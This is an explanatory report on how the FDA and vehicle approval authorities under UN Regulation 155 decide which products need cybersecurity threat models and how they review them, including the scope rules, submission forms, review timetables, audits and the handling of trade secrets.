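# How regulators review cybersecurity threat models for medical devices and road vehicles, and what AI regulators could borrow

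## What the two regimes require and who runs them

A threat model documents what an attacker could target in a system, how they could reach it, what harm could result, and what defenses counter the attack. Engineers write threat models to decide where a design needs protection. For connected medical devices and road vehicles, a regulator also reads them before the product goes on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices in the United States. For vehicles, a national approval authority does it in each country that applies UN Regulation 155, the United Nations rule on vehicle cybersecurity.

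Testing a product, as a regulator would test brakes, is a poor substitute for analyzing its security threats. The manufacturer knows the design far better than any outsider, and the FDA does not even require a device's source code in the file it reviews. A brake test can also stay the same from year to year, but an attacker who finds one route closed looks for another. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's current guidance to manufacturers, therefore treats the likelihood of an attack as impossible to calculate from past incidents, and warns that a weakness tends to become easier to exploit as a device ages. Tests show how a product withstood the attacks the testers tried, while a reviewer can use a threat model to see which attacks the manufacturer considered and look for missing ones. The drawback is that the regulator works largely from an account written by the company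 it regulates.

A few terms recur in both regimes, and an insulin pump that receives readings by radio from a glucose sensor on the patient's skin can illustrate them. An *asset* is anything worth protecting, here the correct dose. A *threat* is a possible cause of harm to an asset, such as someone within radio range sending false readings. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as the pump accepting any correctly formatted message without checking who sent it. A *control* (in Regulation 155, a "mitigation") is a measure that reduces the risk, such as requiring cryptographic proof that each reading comes from the pump's own sensor. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with controls in place, such as an attacker extracting the sensor's secret key and forging readings. A *trust boundary* is a line in the system where one side should verify the other side's data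 before using it, like the one between the pump and the radio link. The FDA calls the residual risk of patient harm controlled if it is low enough to accept and uncontrolled if it is not.

The two regimes differ over whose harm counts. The FDA considers harm to patients and excludes business and reputational risks from its assessment of safety and effectiveness. The vehicle rule is broader. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the consolidated text from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines "risk" to include harm to an organization as well as to an individual. Its annexed list of threats includes the theft of proprietary software from the car, so a vehicle maker has to analyse some attacks that do not endanger anyone on the road.

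### The FDA: a short statute and a long guidance

Congress added section 524B, printed in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, to US device law in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", broadly those with software and some means of connecting to the internet. A company that wants permission to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device is on the market. The plan must include a procedure for coordinated disclosure, under which outside researchers can report a flaw and the company can publish it in an orderly way. The company must also supply a software bill of materials, an inventory of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

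The duty listed between those two is the broadest. The company must "design, develop, and maintain processes and procedures" that give a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also issue updates, on a regular and justified cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The last clause lets the government add requirements by regulation, though the FDA notes that it has no obligation to do so.

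The FDA's guidance of 3 February 2026 recommends that manufacturers carry out threat modeling throughout the design process, cover every element of the system the device works in, and include the documentation in their premarket submission, the application for permission to sell the device. The term "threat model" does not appear in section 524B. Each page of the guidance is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and the FDA explains that "should" marks a suggestion and that a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

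On paper, then, a manufacturer could decline to write a threat model, but doing so would be unwise. The statute sets a standard of "reasonable assurance" without listing the documents needed to meet it. The guidance recommends those documents, and the FDA tells manufacturers to use them to show that they meet the standard. A company that leaves out the threat model still has to show by other means that it looked for the ways an attacker could harm a patient and dealt with what it found, which would probably amount to a threat model under another name. The statute also obliges applicants to include whatever information the government may require to ensure that the device meets the cybersecurity requirements, so ignoring a reviewer's question would be risky.

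The FDA can enforce these requirements by refusing to let a device onto the market. Most devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission arguing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. The agency may ask for more data. If the answer is inadequate, it would likely find the device not substantially equivalent, because nurses depend on accurate alarms. The device could not then be sold through the 510(k) route. Separately, the maker of a cyber device commits a prohibited act under device law if it fails in its statutory duty to maintain secure processes and issue updates.

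Manufacturers' remaining freedom is mostly in their choice of method. They may use any threat modeling technique or combination of techniques, provided they explain the choice. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, states that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures, but that the FDA expects companies to conduct risk assessments and threat modeling.

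Congress built the scheme around guidance. The same Act told the government to review the FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance within two years and periodically after that, consulting the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and taking feedback from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. Guidance suits a field where attacks change faster than legislation, but relying on it gives the threat model, the most important document in the review, the weakest legal basis.

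The FDA runs the whole process. It wrote the recommendations, its centres for devices and for biological products receive the submissions, and it makes the decision.

### Regulation 155: one rule, many authorities

Vehicle approval is based on a treaty made in Geneva on 20 March 1958, usually called the 1958 Agreement. Its members adopt common technical regulations for vehicles, and a member that applies a regulation recognises approvals that other members grant under it. Each approval is a type approval, which covers a vehicle design and every car built to that design. A mark on the car identifies the country that granted the approval. For example, E 4 stands for the Netherlands.

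Each country names an approval authority, which grants, refuses or withdraws approvals, and one or more technical services, which do the assessment and testing. Countries divide the work between the two differently. In Britain, the authority is the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA). Its *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the agency's approach as based on audits, with interviews as well as documents, and as very different from conventional vehicle regulation. Italy's transport ministry, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, set out its arrangements in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). The authority audits the company through a commission with a chair, a cybersecurity expert and an expert in management systems, while technical services within the ministry assess the vehicle. The cybersecurity expert needs an engineering or architecture degree, five years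 in a technical service and at least 40 hours of training on Regulation 155 and the related industry standard. The ministry does not require experience of attacking or defending real systems, though it expects outside experts to help with the tests.

Approval comes in two stages. The manufacturer first obtains a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cyber security management system (CSMS), meaning its processes for handling cyber risk from development until the last vehicle of a type is off the road. While the certificate is valid, the manufacturer can apply for type approval of a particular vehicle. The threat model matters at both stages. CSMS auditors check whether the company has a sound process for identifying and rating risks, and vehicle assessors review what that process produced.

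The FDA's 510(k) review has no equivalent of the first stage, in which a vehicle authority assesses the company before it reviews a vehicle. Device manufacturers must run a quality management system, and they can submit the documents it generates as evidence, but the FDA states that it does not evaluate compliance with the quality rule when it decides whether a device is substantially equivalent. Its reviewers judge the company's processes mainly by what those processes produce.

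UNECE's text requires the vehicle manufacturer to produce an "exhaustive risk assessment". Nobody can prove that a list of possible attacks is complete, but the surrounding provisions make the requirement workable by specifying what the assessment must cover. The manufacturer must identify the critical elements of the vehicle, consider each element and how the elements interact, and consider connections to external systems. It must also address every threat in an annexed list, which runs from a dishonest employee with access to the company's servers to a malicious dongle in the diagnostic port. Omitting the risks tied to a listed threat is by itself a ground for refusing approval. Beyond this fixed minimum, the manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk", which requires the assessor to use judgement. Unlike the FDA's recommendation, the assessment is required by law, and an authority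 must refuse a vehicle whose manufacturer has not done it.

Regulation 155 does not prescribe a method for the assessment. Most of the industry uses ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineering society SAE International published in August 2021. Clause 15 of the standard sets out methods for threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the vehicle industry's form of threat model. SAE Update (2021), the society's newsletter, describes them as ways to determine how far a threat scenario could affect a road user, and says engineers can apply them at any point in the life of a part. ISO (2021) describes the standard as "not legally mandatory" but increasingly a de facto requirement.

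UNECE's regulation cites ISO/SAE 21434 in a footnote, as one example of the risk assessment knowledge that assessors should have. The UN working party on automated and connected vehicles agreed in 2020 that the regulation "stands on its own", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. But the working party also endorsed an interpretation document for authorities new to the subject, and the UN updated that document in 2022 to match the published standard, according to a later report on the site. The VCA tells manufacturers that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard. Together with the Italian training rule, this makes the system look similar to the FDA's. A manufacturer may use another method, but it will be explaining that method to people trained on ISO/SAE 21434.

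Mutual recognition creates a problem that the FDA does not have. If every member honours every approval, a manufacturer gains by applying to the member that interprets "exhaustive" most loosely. *Cybersecurity Approval Criteria* (2024), an SAE International paper, says in its abstract that recognition presupposes uniform criteria, but that under a risk-based standard it is hard to judge whether a company has dealt with its threats appropriately.

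UNECE requires the authorities to share their methods and approvals with each other. At least 14 days before granting its first approval, an authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database, and the others have 14 days to comment. If they cannot settle a disagreement, the working party agrees on a common interpretation, which binds them all. Within 14 days of each approval, the authority uploads the approval and its supporting documents for the others to study.

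This may not produce even-handed reviews. The authorities needed several workshops before the UN amended the interpretation document in 2023. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one topic was whether an authority could recognise a CSMS certificate from another country. Italy's 2022 methods let a manufacturer submit a foreign certificate only as a supplement to its own file.

### How the rules reached their present form

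The FDA acted first, issuing final guidance on premarket submissions in 2014 and on devices already in use in 2016. It replaced the premarket guidance in September 2023 to reflect powers Congress had granted in 2022. *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance clarifies SBOM requirements* (Al-Faruque, 2023) described the replacement as almost a decade in the making. The FDA then issued a draft in March 2024, a new final version in June 2025, and the current version in February 2026. The UN adopted Regulation 155 for vehicles in 2020, a year before ISO/SAE 21434 was final, which may be why the regulation relies on the standard so little. The EU applied the regulation to new vehicle types from 6 July 2022 and to existing types from 7 July 2024, with later dates for small production runs.

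The FDA made only minor changes to its cybersecurity guidance when it reissued it in 2026. On 2 February 2026 a new Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) took effect for device makers, replacing most of the agency's own quality requirements with those of ISO 13485, an international standard that many other regulators already use. The FDA reissued the guidance the next day, using its procedure for minor revisions. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency replaced references to the old rule with references to the new one and cut a passage on design requirements that quoted repealed provisions. The only change to the title was the addition of the word "Management". DLA Piper lists threat modeling, security testing and the software bill of materials among the expectations that predate the new version. A manufacturer with a threat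 model written to the June 2025 guidance would need to change little beyond its citations to the quality rule.

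## Deciding which products need a threat model

Before a threat model can be reviewed, the manufacturer and the regulator have to decide whether the product needs one. For medical devices, the legal duty depends on whether the product can connect to the internet and on the kind of permission its maker wants from the FDA. For vehicles, it depends on the vehicle's category and whether it has a computer on board.

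### What counts as a cyber device

Section 524B sets three conditions, and a cyber device meets all of them.

The device must include software that the "sponsor", the company applying to sell the device, has validated, installed or authorized. The FDA counts firmware, which is software stored in a device's own memory chips, and programmable logic, which consists of chips that have no function until someone programs them. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rule by moving a function from an ordinary program into a programmable chip. Software that a hospital adds without the sponsor's approval presumably does not count.

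It must also have "the ability to connect to the internet", and most of the argument is about this phrase. The FDA includes any device that can connect "whether intentionally or unintentionally, through any means". Its examples are Wi-Fi, cellular and cloud connections, Bluetooth, magnetic induction, and connectors such as USB, ethernet and serial ports. Magnetic induction can send data to an implant. A coil in the clinician's programming unit varies a magnetic field, which induces a current carrying the data in a second coil inside the patient. Even a USB port that only service technicians use is enough, because the FDA reasons that the device is able to connect even if the connection is brief.

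Finally, the device must have technological characteristics that "could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats". The FDA does not interpret this condition separately, and it probably excludes very little. The same guidance says that no device can be completely secure, so a manufacturer whose product has software and a connection would struggle to argue that nothing in it could be vulnerable. In *FDA finalizes cyber device "select updates" guidance*, the law firm Hogan Lovells suggests as a rule of thumb that the FDA will probably treat a product as a cyber device if its software can be updated, through the device itself or its surroundings.

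The FDA published this reading in draft in *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024), which gave manufacturers a chance to object. Hayes (2024), in *Stakeholders request tweaks to FDA's device cybersecurity guidance*, reported the comments. Iradimed, which makes infusion pumps and monitors for patients in MRI scanners, called the reading overly broad, saying it would cover any device with a simple radio or data port, even one that could not reach the internet without a third party's attachment. It wanted the FDA to limit the definition to devices that have built-in connection capability and are intentionally connected.

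The statute gives little support to Iradimed's point about intention, because it refers to an ability to connect and does not mention a purpose. Iradimed's other point is harder to dismiss, because a pump that needs someone else's adapter to reach a network arguably lacks that ability.

The FDA's answer, kept from the draft in the final text, is that if a device can be connected, someone may connect it, whatever the sponsor intended. The agency cites WannaCry, the ransomware that hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world. Iradimed had asked for a narrower reading, but the FDA spelled out its broad one by adding the explanations of magnetic induction and USB servicing to the final version. WannaCry is good evidence that attacks reach devices on hospital networks, but it is less relevant to a pump that needs an adapter.

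AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, gave a better argument when it asked for clearer wording. It noted that Bluetooth Low Energy has no internet address but can give an attacker a path from a device on the network to one paired with it. An adapter could do the same. The FDA therefore has the better case on security, even if the statutory wording is open to dispute. Its guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may argue for the narrower reading, but the FDA also decides on the manufacturer's submission.

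### Devices outside the legal duty

Section 524B applies only to five kinds of submission: the 510(k), premarket approval (for the riskiest devices), the De Novo request (for new kinds of device), the product development protocol and the humanitarian device exemption (for rare conditions). It does not cover the investigational device exemption, which a company files to try an unapproved device on patients. It also does not cover low-risk devices that need no submission, however well connected they are.

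The FDA's guidance is much broader and applies to any device with software or programmable logic, whether or not it connects to a network. It also covers clinical trials and devices that need no submission. The recommendations for trials are less demanding. For example, the FDA wants the consent form to mention cybersecurity risks but does not specifically recommend submitting test results.

How much a manufacturer should document depends on the device's cybersecurity risk. The FDA gives the example of a thermometer. If it is simple and unconnected, a risk assessment may show little risk, and the manufacturer then needs few security controls and has to describe only the device's own hardware and software. If the thermometer connects to a network, or is part of a safety-critical control loop in which another machine acts on its readings, the FDA expects substantially more design work and documentation.

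This scale is separate from the one the FDA uses for software in general, because devices with risky software are not always easier to attack than devices with simple software. A device's risk also depends on what an attacker could reach through it. The FDA notes that an attacker might use a connected thermometer to get at other equipment in the hospital, even though the thermometer seems less dangerous than a connected surgical robot.

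Under this arrangement, the manufacturer's own risk assessment determines how much documentation the manufacturer must provide. A reviewer who receives little documentation should start by reviewing the assessment that justified it.

### Changes to a device already on sale

A manufacturer that modifies a cyber device has to satisfy section 524B again if the change requires one of the listed submissions. Other FDA guidance determines when a change requires one. The amount of paperwork then depends on the kind of change.

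The FDA expects the full documentation, including the threat model, for changes that may affect cybersecurity. Its examples are a different encryption or authentication algorithm, a new way of connecting, and a new software update mechanism.

For changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as new materials or a new sterilisation method, a short statement is enough. The manufacturer refers to its earlier plan for handling vulnerabilities and summarises any changes to it. It states whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, and whether it has fixed any vulnerabilities with uncontrolled risk since the last authorisation. It also supplies a software bill of materials. If the FDA has never received a vulnerability plan for the device, the manufacturer must now provide one, even if the only change is a new plastic in the casing.

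The draft had asked for more: a summary of every vulnerability found since the last authorization and an account of any limits on updating the device, with an assessment of the residual risk (Baumhardt and Lenz, 2024, *Can a Device Be Found Not Substantially Equivalent Because of Cybersecurity Risks?*). Hogan Lovells reports that manufacturers were unsure how much the draft's "summary assessment" had to cover. The final questions are easier to answer, but the answers give a reviewer less information about vulnerabilities that the manufacturer considers tolerable.

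One of the FDA's examples of a harmless change, an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone, deserves some suspicion. If the maker of an insulin pump alters the dosing algorithm so that the pump acts on a sensor reading without asking the patient to confirm it, a forged reading can do more harm, even though an attacker's route to the pump is the same as before. The FDA can still address such a case, because it offers the examples only "in general" and intends to consider known cybersecurity concerns whatever the change. But the manufacturer is still the first to judge which kind of change it has made.

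### Which vehicles Regulation 155 covers, and from when

UNECE's current text of Regulation 155, in force since January 2025, covers vehicles in four categories if they have at least one electronic control unit (a small computer that runs a function such as braking), whether or not they connect to a network. The categories are M (passenger vehicles), N (goods vehicles), O (trailers) and L (two- and three-wheelers and light quads). A car with no modem still needs approval, and its threat model has to cover attacks through the diagnostic port or a garage's software update.

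Motorcycle makers in particular should check the regulation's current text, because the VCA's summary, updated in May 2026, still includes a limit that the regulation no longer contains. The summary lists only quads from category L, and only those with automated driving at Level 3 or above, meaning the vehicle can drive itself under some conditions.

Manufacturers should develop a vehicle under their CSMS, but the regulation makes two allowances for types first approved before 1 July 2024, or before 1 July 2029 for category L. A manufacturer that can demonstrate it could not develop the vehicle that way may instead show that it adequately considered cybersecurity during development. It may also replace a mitigation on the regulation's list that is not technically feasible. Both allowances carry over to every later extension of the approval, so an old design can keep them for years.

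National and EU law determine when approval becomes compulsory. The EU's dates for ordinary production have passed, and the VCA gives 7 July 2026 as the date for existing approvals of small-series and special purpose vehicles. The VCA's list of EU cybersecurity dates covers passenger and goods vehicles but gives no date for trailers. A trailer with electronics is within the regulation's scope, but its maker has to check separately whether a given market requires approval.

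Great Britain's legislation took effect later, on 13 November 2025, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025), and new vehicle types have had to comply since 1 June 2026. The Department for Transport's consultation response, *GB type approval scheme*, set 1 June 2027 for complete vehicles and 1 June 2028 for "completed" ones, which one company finishes on a base that another has built. Special purpose vehicles follow on 7 July 2029. A manufacturer that already holds a Regulation 155 approval for another market can add it to its British approval.

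### The proposed exemption for negligible risk

A threshold of one control unit is awkward for companies that convert vehicles. A firm that turns vans into ambulances or motor caravans installs a lot of equipment, much of it useless to an attacker.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* summarises a proposal from May 2026 that would exempt two kinds of equipment from further assessment. The first is equipment with negligible cyber risk of its own, provided that it connects only through an approved interface and that installing it does not affect the cybersecurity management system (CSMS). The second is standard domestic, business or industrial equipment, such as a refrigerator in a motor caravan, that takes only power from the vehicle, is unmodified and complies with any cybersecurity rules that apply to it. The manufacturer would list the exempted equipment in its application so that the authority could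 see what the assessment left out.

The idea came out of a workshop on implementing the regulation, and the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles adopted the amendment at its session of 14–18 September 2026. The amendment is not yet in force. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports that the bodies that adopt UN vehicle regulations are due to vote on it in March 2027, as draft Supplement 4. Guidance on converted vehicles is due for adoption at the same session. Under that guidance, a conversion needs a new approval unless the manufacturer has clear evidence that the original one remains valid. The manufacturer must also explain why it considers a risk negligible, so it will have to consider how someone might attack the equipment, which amounts to a small threat model.

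### Four cases

An infusion pump with no radio is still a cyber device if a technician services its software once a year through a USB port. The pump contains software, the FDA treats the port as an ability to connect, and malware on the technician's laptop could attack the pump through it. If the pump's maker files a 510(k), section 524B applies and the FDA will expect a threat model that covers the service laptop.

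A device with software but no radio and no data port is not a cyber device, because it cannot connect. The FDA's guidance still recommends a threat model, which can be short. The reviewer should ask how the software got onto the chip, since a serial connector hidden inside the casing would make the product a cyber device. Some manufacturers disable their ports in the factory. Hayes reports that AdvaMed proposed letting them document this and justify less testing. The guidance contains no specific rule on disabled ports, so a prudent manufacturer would include proof that nobody can reactivate them.

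Regulation 155 does not apply to a trailer without an electronic control unit, so the manufacturer does not have to give the authority a threat model. Adding an electronic braking controller would bring the same trailer within the regulation.

Whether a new variant of an approved car needs its own threat model depends on what has changed. Under UNECE's text, vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's type designation and do not differ in the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces that affect cybersecurity. A variant with a longer body and identical electronics stays within the approved type and can use the existing threat model. A variant that adds a cellular modem has a new external interface, so it probably counts as a new type and needs its own risk assessment. The word "essential" leaves the approval authority some discretion,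 and it could treat the modem as a modification of the approved type instead. The manufacturer would still have to notify the authority, which may then carry out a further assessment. In either case, the manufacturer has to revise the threat model.

### What each trigger catches and misses

The FDA's test is good at catching products whose makers never thought of them as connected, like the pump with the service port. Its weakness is that it applies only when a manufacturer makes a submission. A manufacturer that obtained permission before 29 March 2023 and hasn't since made a change that requires a new submission doesn't have to give the FDA a section 524B file, even if its device is online all day. The same is true for a connected device that is exempt from the 510(k).

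The vehicle test is cruder but harder to evade, because a manufacturer can dispute whether a serial port counts as an internet connection but can hardly dispute that a car contains a computer. Neither test depends on how capable the product is, unlike the computing-power thresholds in some AI laws. The drawback of the vehicle test is that it also covers trivial equipment, which the 2026 amendment is meant to exclude.

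The regulation also leaves replacement parts to other legislation, and the VCA notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under it, so the maker of a tracking device that plugs into the diagnostic port cannot apply. At a meeting in April 2026, Britain proposed a way to approve components separately, and GlobalAutoRegs records that a subgroup is now developing the idea. At the same meeting, Britain raised concerns about companies that will operate automated vehicles remotely. An attacker who broke into such a company could send commands to its cars. The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider interactions with external systems, so it should already cover this threat. But Britain argued that the regulation specifically requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers and does not define how they should manage risks from customers, such as these operators.

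## How a review runs, step by step

The FDA reviews a file that the manufacturer uploads. A vehicle authority reads documents and also sends people to the manufacturer. In Italy they go twice, once to audit the company and once to assess the vehicle.

### From early meeting to decision at the FDA

A device manufacturer can ask the FDA for feedback on a planned submission through an optional request called a Q-submission. The current guidance on these requests is *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025). A manufacturer may ask for written feedback or a meeting, according to an FDA bulletin (2025). It can get this advice while design changes are still cheap. For example, the maker of an insulin pump could ask whether its threat model should cover the patient's phone, and have an answer before building the link between the two. When the company later applies,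 it has to list earlier submissions for the same device, including Q-submissions. A reviewer can then look up the advice and check whether the company followed it.

The application is an interactive PDF called eSTAR (electronic Submission Template And Resource). With some exemptions, the FDA has required it for 510(k)s since 1 October 2023 and for De Novo requests since 1 October 2025. It is optional for premarket approval applications. The FDA's *eSTAR Program* explains that applicants see only the questions that are relevant given their earlier answers, and that the FDA's online portal rejects incomplete forms.

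The FDA's *Electronic Submission Template for Medical Device 510(k) Submissions* (2022) lists 22 sections, one of which covers cybersecurity and interoperability. According to Harbor Labs, a security consultancy, the manufacturer uses this section to supply its threat model, an explanation of the method behind it, and four architecture views, which are diagrams with explanatory text. The views cover the whole system, attacks that could harm many patients, the way the device receives updates, and specific uses where security matters. Harbor Labs also lists a risk assessment, test reports, a software bill of materials with an end-of-support date for each component, and a separate question about unmitigated risks of harm to multiple patients.

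The threat model takes up little of the form. Blue Goat Cyber's *nIVD eSTAR v6.2 cybersecurity only*, a security firm's extract from the form, has one item for threat modeling and architecture views and six for the software bill of materials. Applicants cannot put tables or graphs into the form's text boxes, so a threat model with diagrams has to be an attachment. A person has to judge the quality of that attachment, because the software can detect only that a document is there.

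The FDA released version 7.0 of the form on 1 June 2026 with one new cybersecurity field, a text box about security controls, according to Blue Goat Cyber's *eSTAR v6.2 vs v7.0 cybersecurity source extract*. Under the help text, a manufacturer that supplies something other than the recommended documents should describe the alternative and justify it. A company would use this field to defend an unusual approach to threat modeling.

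After the upload, the FDA checks the fee and the file format, and usually tells the manufacturer within seven days if either is wrong. Technical screening follows, normally within 15 days of receipt. Staff check that the answers describe the device accurately and that every question calling for an attachment has at least one relevant document. A wrong answer can make the form skip later questions. For example, a company that wrongly reported that its pump had no software might never see the cybersecurity questions.

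If a submission fails screening, the FDA puts it on hold for up to 180 days, until the manufacturer replaces it. The review clock for a submission that passes starts on the day it arrived, so screening takes up part of the FDA's review time. During screening, the FDA checks whether the form's answers are accurate and its attachments are relevant, so a careless threat model for the right device would probably pass.

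A lead reviewer then examines the substance of the submission. The FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* explains that the agency assigns each submission to an office by device type and medical specialty, so the lead reviewer of an insulin pump may know more about diabetes than about encryption. The FDA does have security staff. It had a Cybersecurity Workgroup in 2018, and its cybersecurity guidance gives a dedicated address for questions. But *510(k) Submission Process* does not explain when a lead reviewer should bring in a security specialist, or what training either of them needs.

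The lead reviewer should contact the manufacturer about the substance of the submission within 60 days of receipt. If the remaining faults look fixable in the time available, the two sides settle them without stopping the review clock, for example by telephone. Otherwise the FDA sends an additional information request, which stops the clock. The manufacturer then has 180 days to answer every point and cannot get an extension. If it misses the deadline, the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn.

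Answering some of the FDA's questions requires engineering work. Suppose the reviewer notices that the pump accepts glucose readings without checking where they came from. The manufacturer may have to add authentication, test it, and revise the threat model and the architecture views, all within the 180 days. The manufacturer then sends back the whole form, with each question copied above its answer and new documents attached to the sections that changed. Reviewers can sort the attachments by date to find the new ones.

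The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 "FDA days", which are calendar days minus any time on hold for an additional information request. If the request goes out on day 60 and the manufacturer takes the full 180 days to answer, the FDA can decide 270 days after receiving the submission and still meet its goal. This is one of the performance goals attached to the user fees that manufacturers pay to fund reviews. If the agency has not decided after 100 FDA days, it sends the manufacturer written feedback on the main unresolved topics and estimates when it will finish.

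This timetable gives reviewers a reason to find serious problems early. A reviewer who first notices a missing attack path on day 80 has ten days left to resolve it with the clock running. Reviewers must also use the 90 days to assess the rest of the submission, including sterility, labelling and clinical evidence where they apply.

### What inspectors found in 2018

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog, published a study of these reviews in September 2018, titled *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity Into the Premarket Review*. Investigators interviewed FDA reviewers, their managers and members of the Cybersecurity Workgroup. They also read 22 submissions for networked devices that the FDA had cleared or approved in 2016, along with the reviewers' notes. The study is now mainly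 of historical interest because it predates both section 524B and eSTAR.

Reviewers at the time looked for a hazard analysis, or for a matrix of the device's cybersecurity risks, the threats the manufacturer had considered and the controls against them. If the FDA learned of a threat to one company's product, such as a cardiac device, reviewers also considered it when they examined similar devices from other companies. A manufacturer cannot easily do this itself because it does not see its competitors' submissions.

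Reviewers often had to ask for more information. *FDA Vows to Update Cybersecurity Guidance* (2018), an article by the law firm Reed Smith, describes one case from the study. After the FDA followed up with a company about its cardiovascular software, the company supplied a full cybersecurity plan and an updated traceability matrix, a table linking risks to controls and tests.

HHS OIG found that the FDA almost always eventually accepted the cybersecurity of networked devices, because manufacturers supplied enough extra information. This is weak evidence that the reviews made devices safer. A manufacturer can improve its documents without changing the device's design, and the sample included only successful submissions, so it can't show how the FDA handled the ones it rejected. HHS OIG also acknowledged that the sample was not representative.

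The study's main criticism was that cybersecurity had no fixed place in the review process. The checklists that the FDA used to turn away incomplete submissions did not mention it. The "Smart" template, the form on which reviewers wrote up their work, had no specific cybersecurity questions and no dedicated section for the results. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA add cybersecurity to the checklists, add it to the template, and encourage manufacturers to raise it in early meetings. The FDA agreed to all three recommendations, and HHS OIG closed them as implemented on 21 February 2020.

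The FDA has since gone further and no longer expects eSTAR submissions to go through the refuse-to-accept check, because the form has a cybersecurity section that applicants must complete where it applies. The form also closely follows the reviewers' template, so manufacturers answer questions in roughly the order reviewers consider them. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, the FDA also said in its reply to the study that it was considering new powers to require a software bill of materials. Congress made that document a legal requirement four years later in section 524B.

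### A vehicle review in Italy

Italy's transport ministry (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili) published a timetable for both stages of vehicle approval in version 1.0 of its procedure, dated 29 July 2022. It planned to revise the procedure as it gained experience, so the timetable shows how the ministry intended to work when the regulation was new.

The manufacturer prepares a folder of evidence, arranged to suit its own processes. Because folders may differ between companies, the manufacturer adds a compliance matrix, a table showing where the folder covers each requirement of Regulation 155. In the ministry's example, the matrix lists the company's chapters on risk assessment method, TARA and risk treatment next to the requirement to identify risks to the vehicle. The FDA instead sets one structure for every manufacturer to follow. A fixed structure is easier for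 the reviewer, but the Italian arrangement lets the assessor see the documents that the company's engineers use, which may reveal more than documents written for a regulator.

When the manufacturer applies for type approval, it also declares that it has not made the same application in another country and that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the type. The declaration makes it harder for a company to try one authority after another until it finds a lenient one.

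The ministry allows at most 21 days for the CSMS audit and 17 for the assessment of a vehicle type:

| Step | CSMS audit (days) | Type assessment (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the CSMS certificate is valid | – | 2 |
| Review documents | 6 | 3 |
| Prepare the visit | 5 | 2 |
| Work on site | 5 | 3 |
| Repeat tests | – | 2 |
| Write the report | 2 | 2 |
| Communicate the findings | 1 | 1 |
| Issue the certificate | 2 | 2 |
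| **Total** | **21** | **17** |

If the company passes the audit only with reservations, the auditors repeat the document review, preparation, visit and report, concentrating on the weak points. This could take up to 18 more days.

These figures are not comparable with the FDA's 90 days, because the Italian teams examine only cybersecurity. Still, three days is very little time to read the "exhaustive" risk assessment of a whole car. Even if all three team members spent all three days on it, they would have nine working days between them. They can probably read only part of the analysis closely, and must otherwise rely on the earlier audit's finding that the company's process for producing it is sound.

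Like the audit commission, the vehicle team has three members: a technical service manager, a cybersecurity expert and a type approval expert. One person may fill two roles, so either team can have as few as two people. The chair of the commission, the technical service manager and the cybersecurity experts each need at least 40 hours of training. The ministry sets no specific training for the management systems expert or the type approval expert.

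At both stages, the cybersecurity expert reads the documents and joins the visit, but the ministry assigns the report to the other two team members, and the person in charge decides the outcome. An expert who thinks the threat model has missed an important attack has to convince the person in charge, unless the expert holds that role too.

Italy's assessors also repeat some of the manufacturer's physical tests, which they supervise at the manufacturer's site or in an accredited laboratory. They choose the tests based on the manufacturer's risk analysis and earlier test results. This concentrates two days of testing on the most important risks, but an attack missing from the threat model may also be missing from the tests. The ministry reduces this problem by telling assessors to pay particular attention to the threats listed in the regulation's annex, and the outside experts who normally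 help with the tests may notice others.

Britain's VCA also works by audit and interview, but its procedure is harder to compare because its public page on Regulation 155 gives no timetable, team size or training requirement. A manufacturer applying in Italy can plan around a published time limit for each step and see which requirements the auditors will score.

### Trade secrets

A good threat model is sensitive because it describes a product's weak points and often its internal design. The two regimes protect this information differently, which affects what a reviewer can learn.

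The FDA takes possession of the documents. It discourages manufacturers from putting passwords on attachments, because passwords make it harder for staff to redact confidential commercial information. Once the agency clears a device, it publishes the device's indications for use and a summary or statement from the manufacturer, but not the threat model.

Regulation 155 lets a manufacturer or supplier claim that information is protected by intellectual property rights or is specific know-how, but they must still give the authority enough of it to do its checks properly. The authority must keep this information confidential. In Italy, the technical service also evaluates the manufacturer's reasons for withholding anything. For the most sensitive material, the ministry relies on the CSMS audit visit, where auditors can read documents that the company will not send.

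Suppliers complicate this because a car contains components from many companies. The VCA advises suppliers to ask each manufacturer what security it requires, because requirements may differ. An assessor who wants to know how a supplier protected a braking computer will therefore usually start with what the vehicle manufacturer knows, and the supplier may not have told the manufacturer everything.

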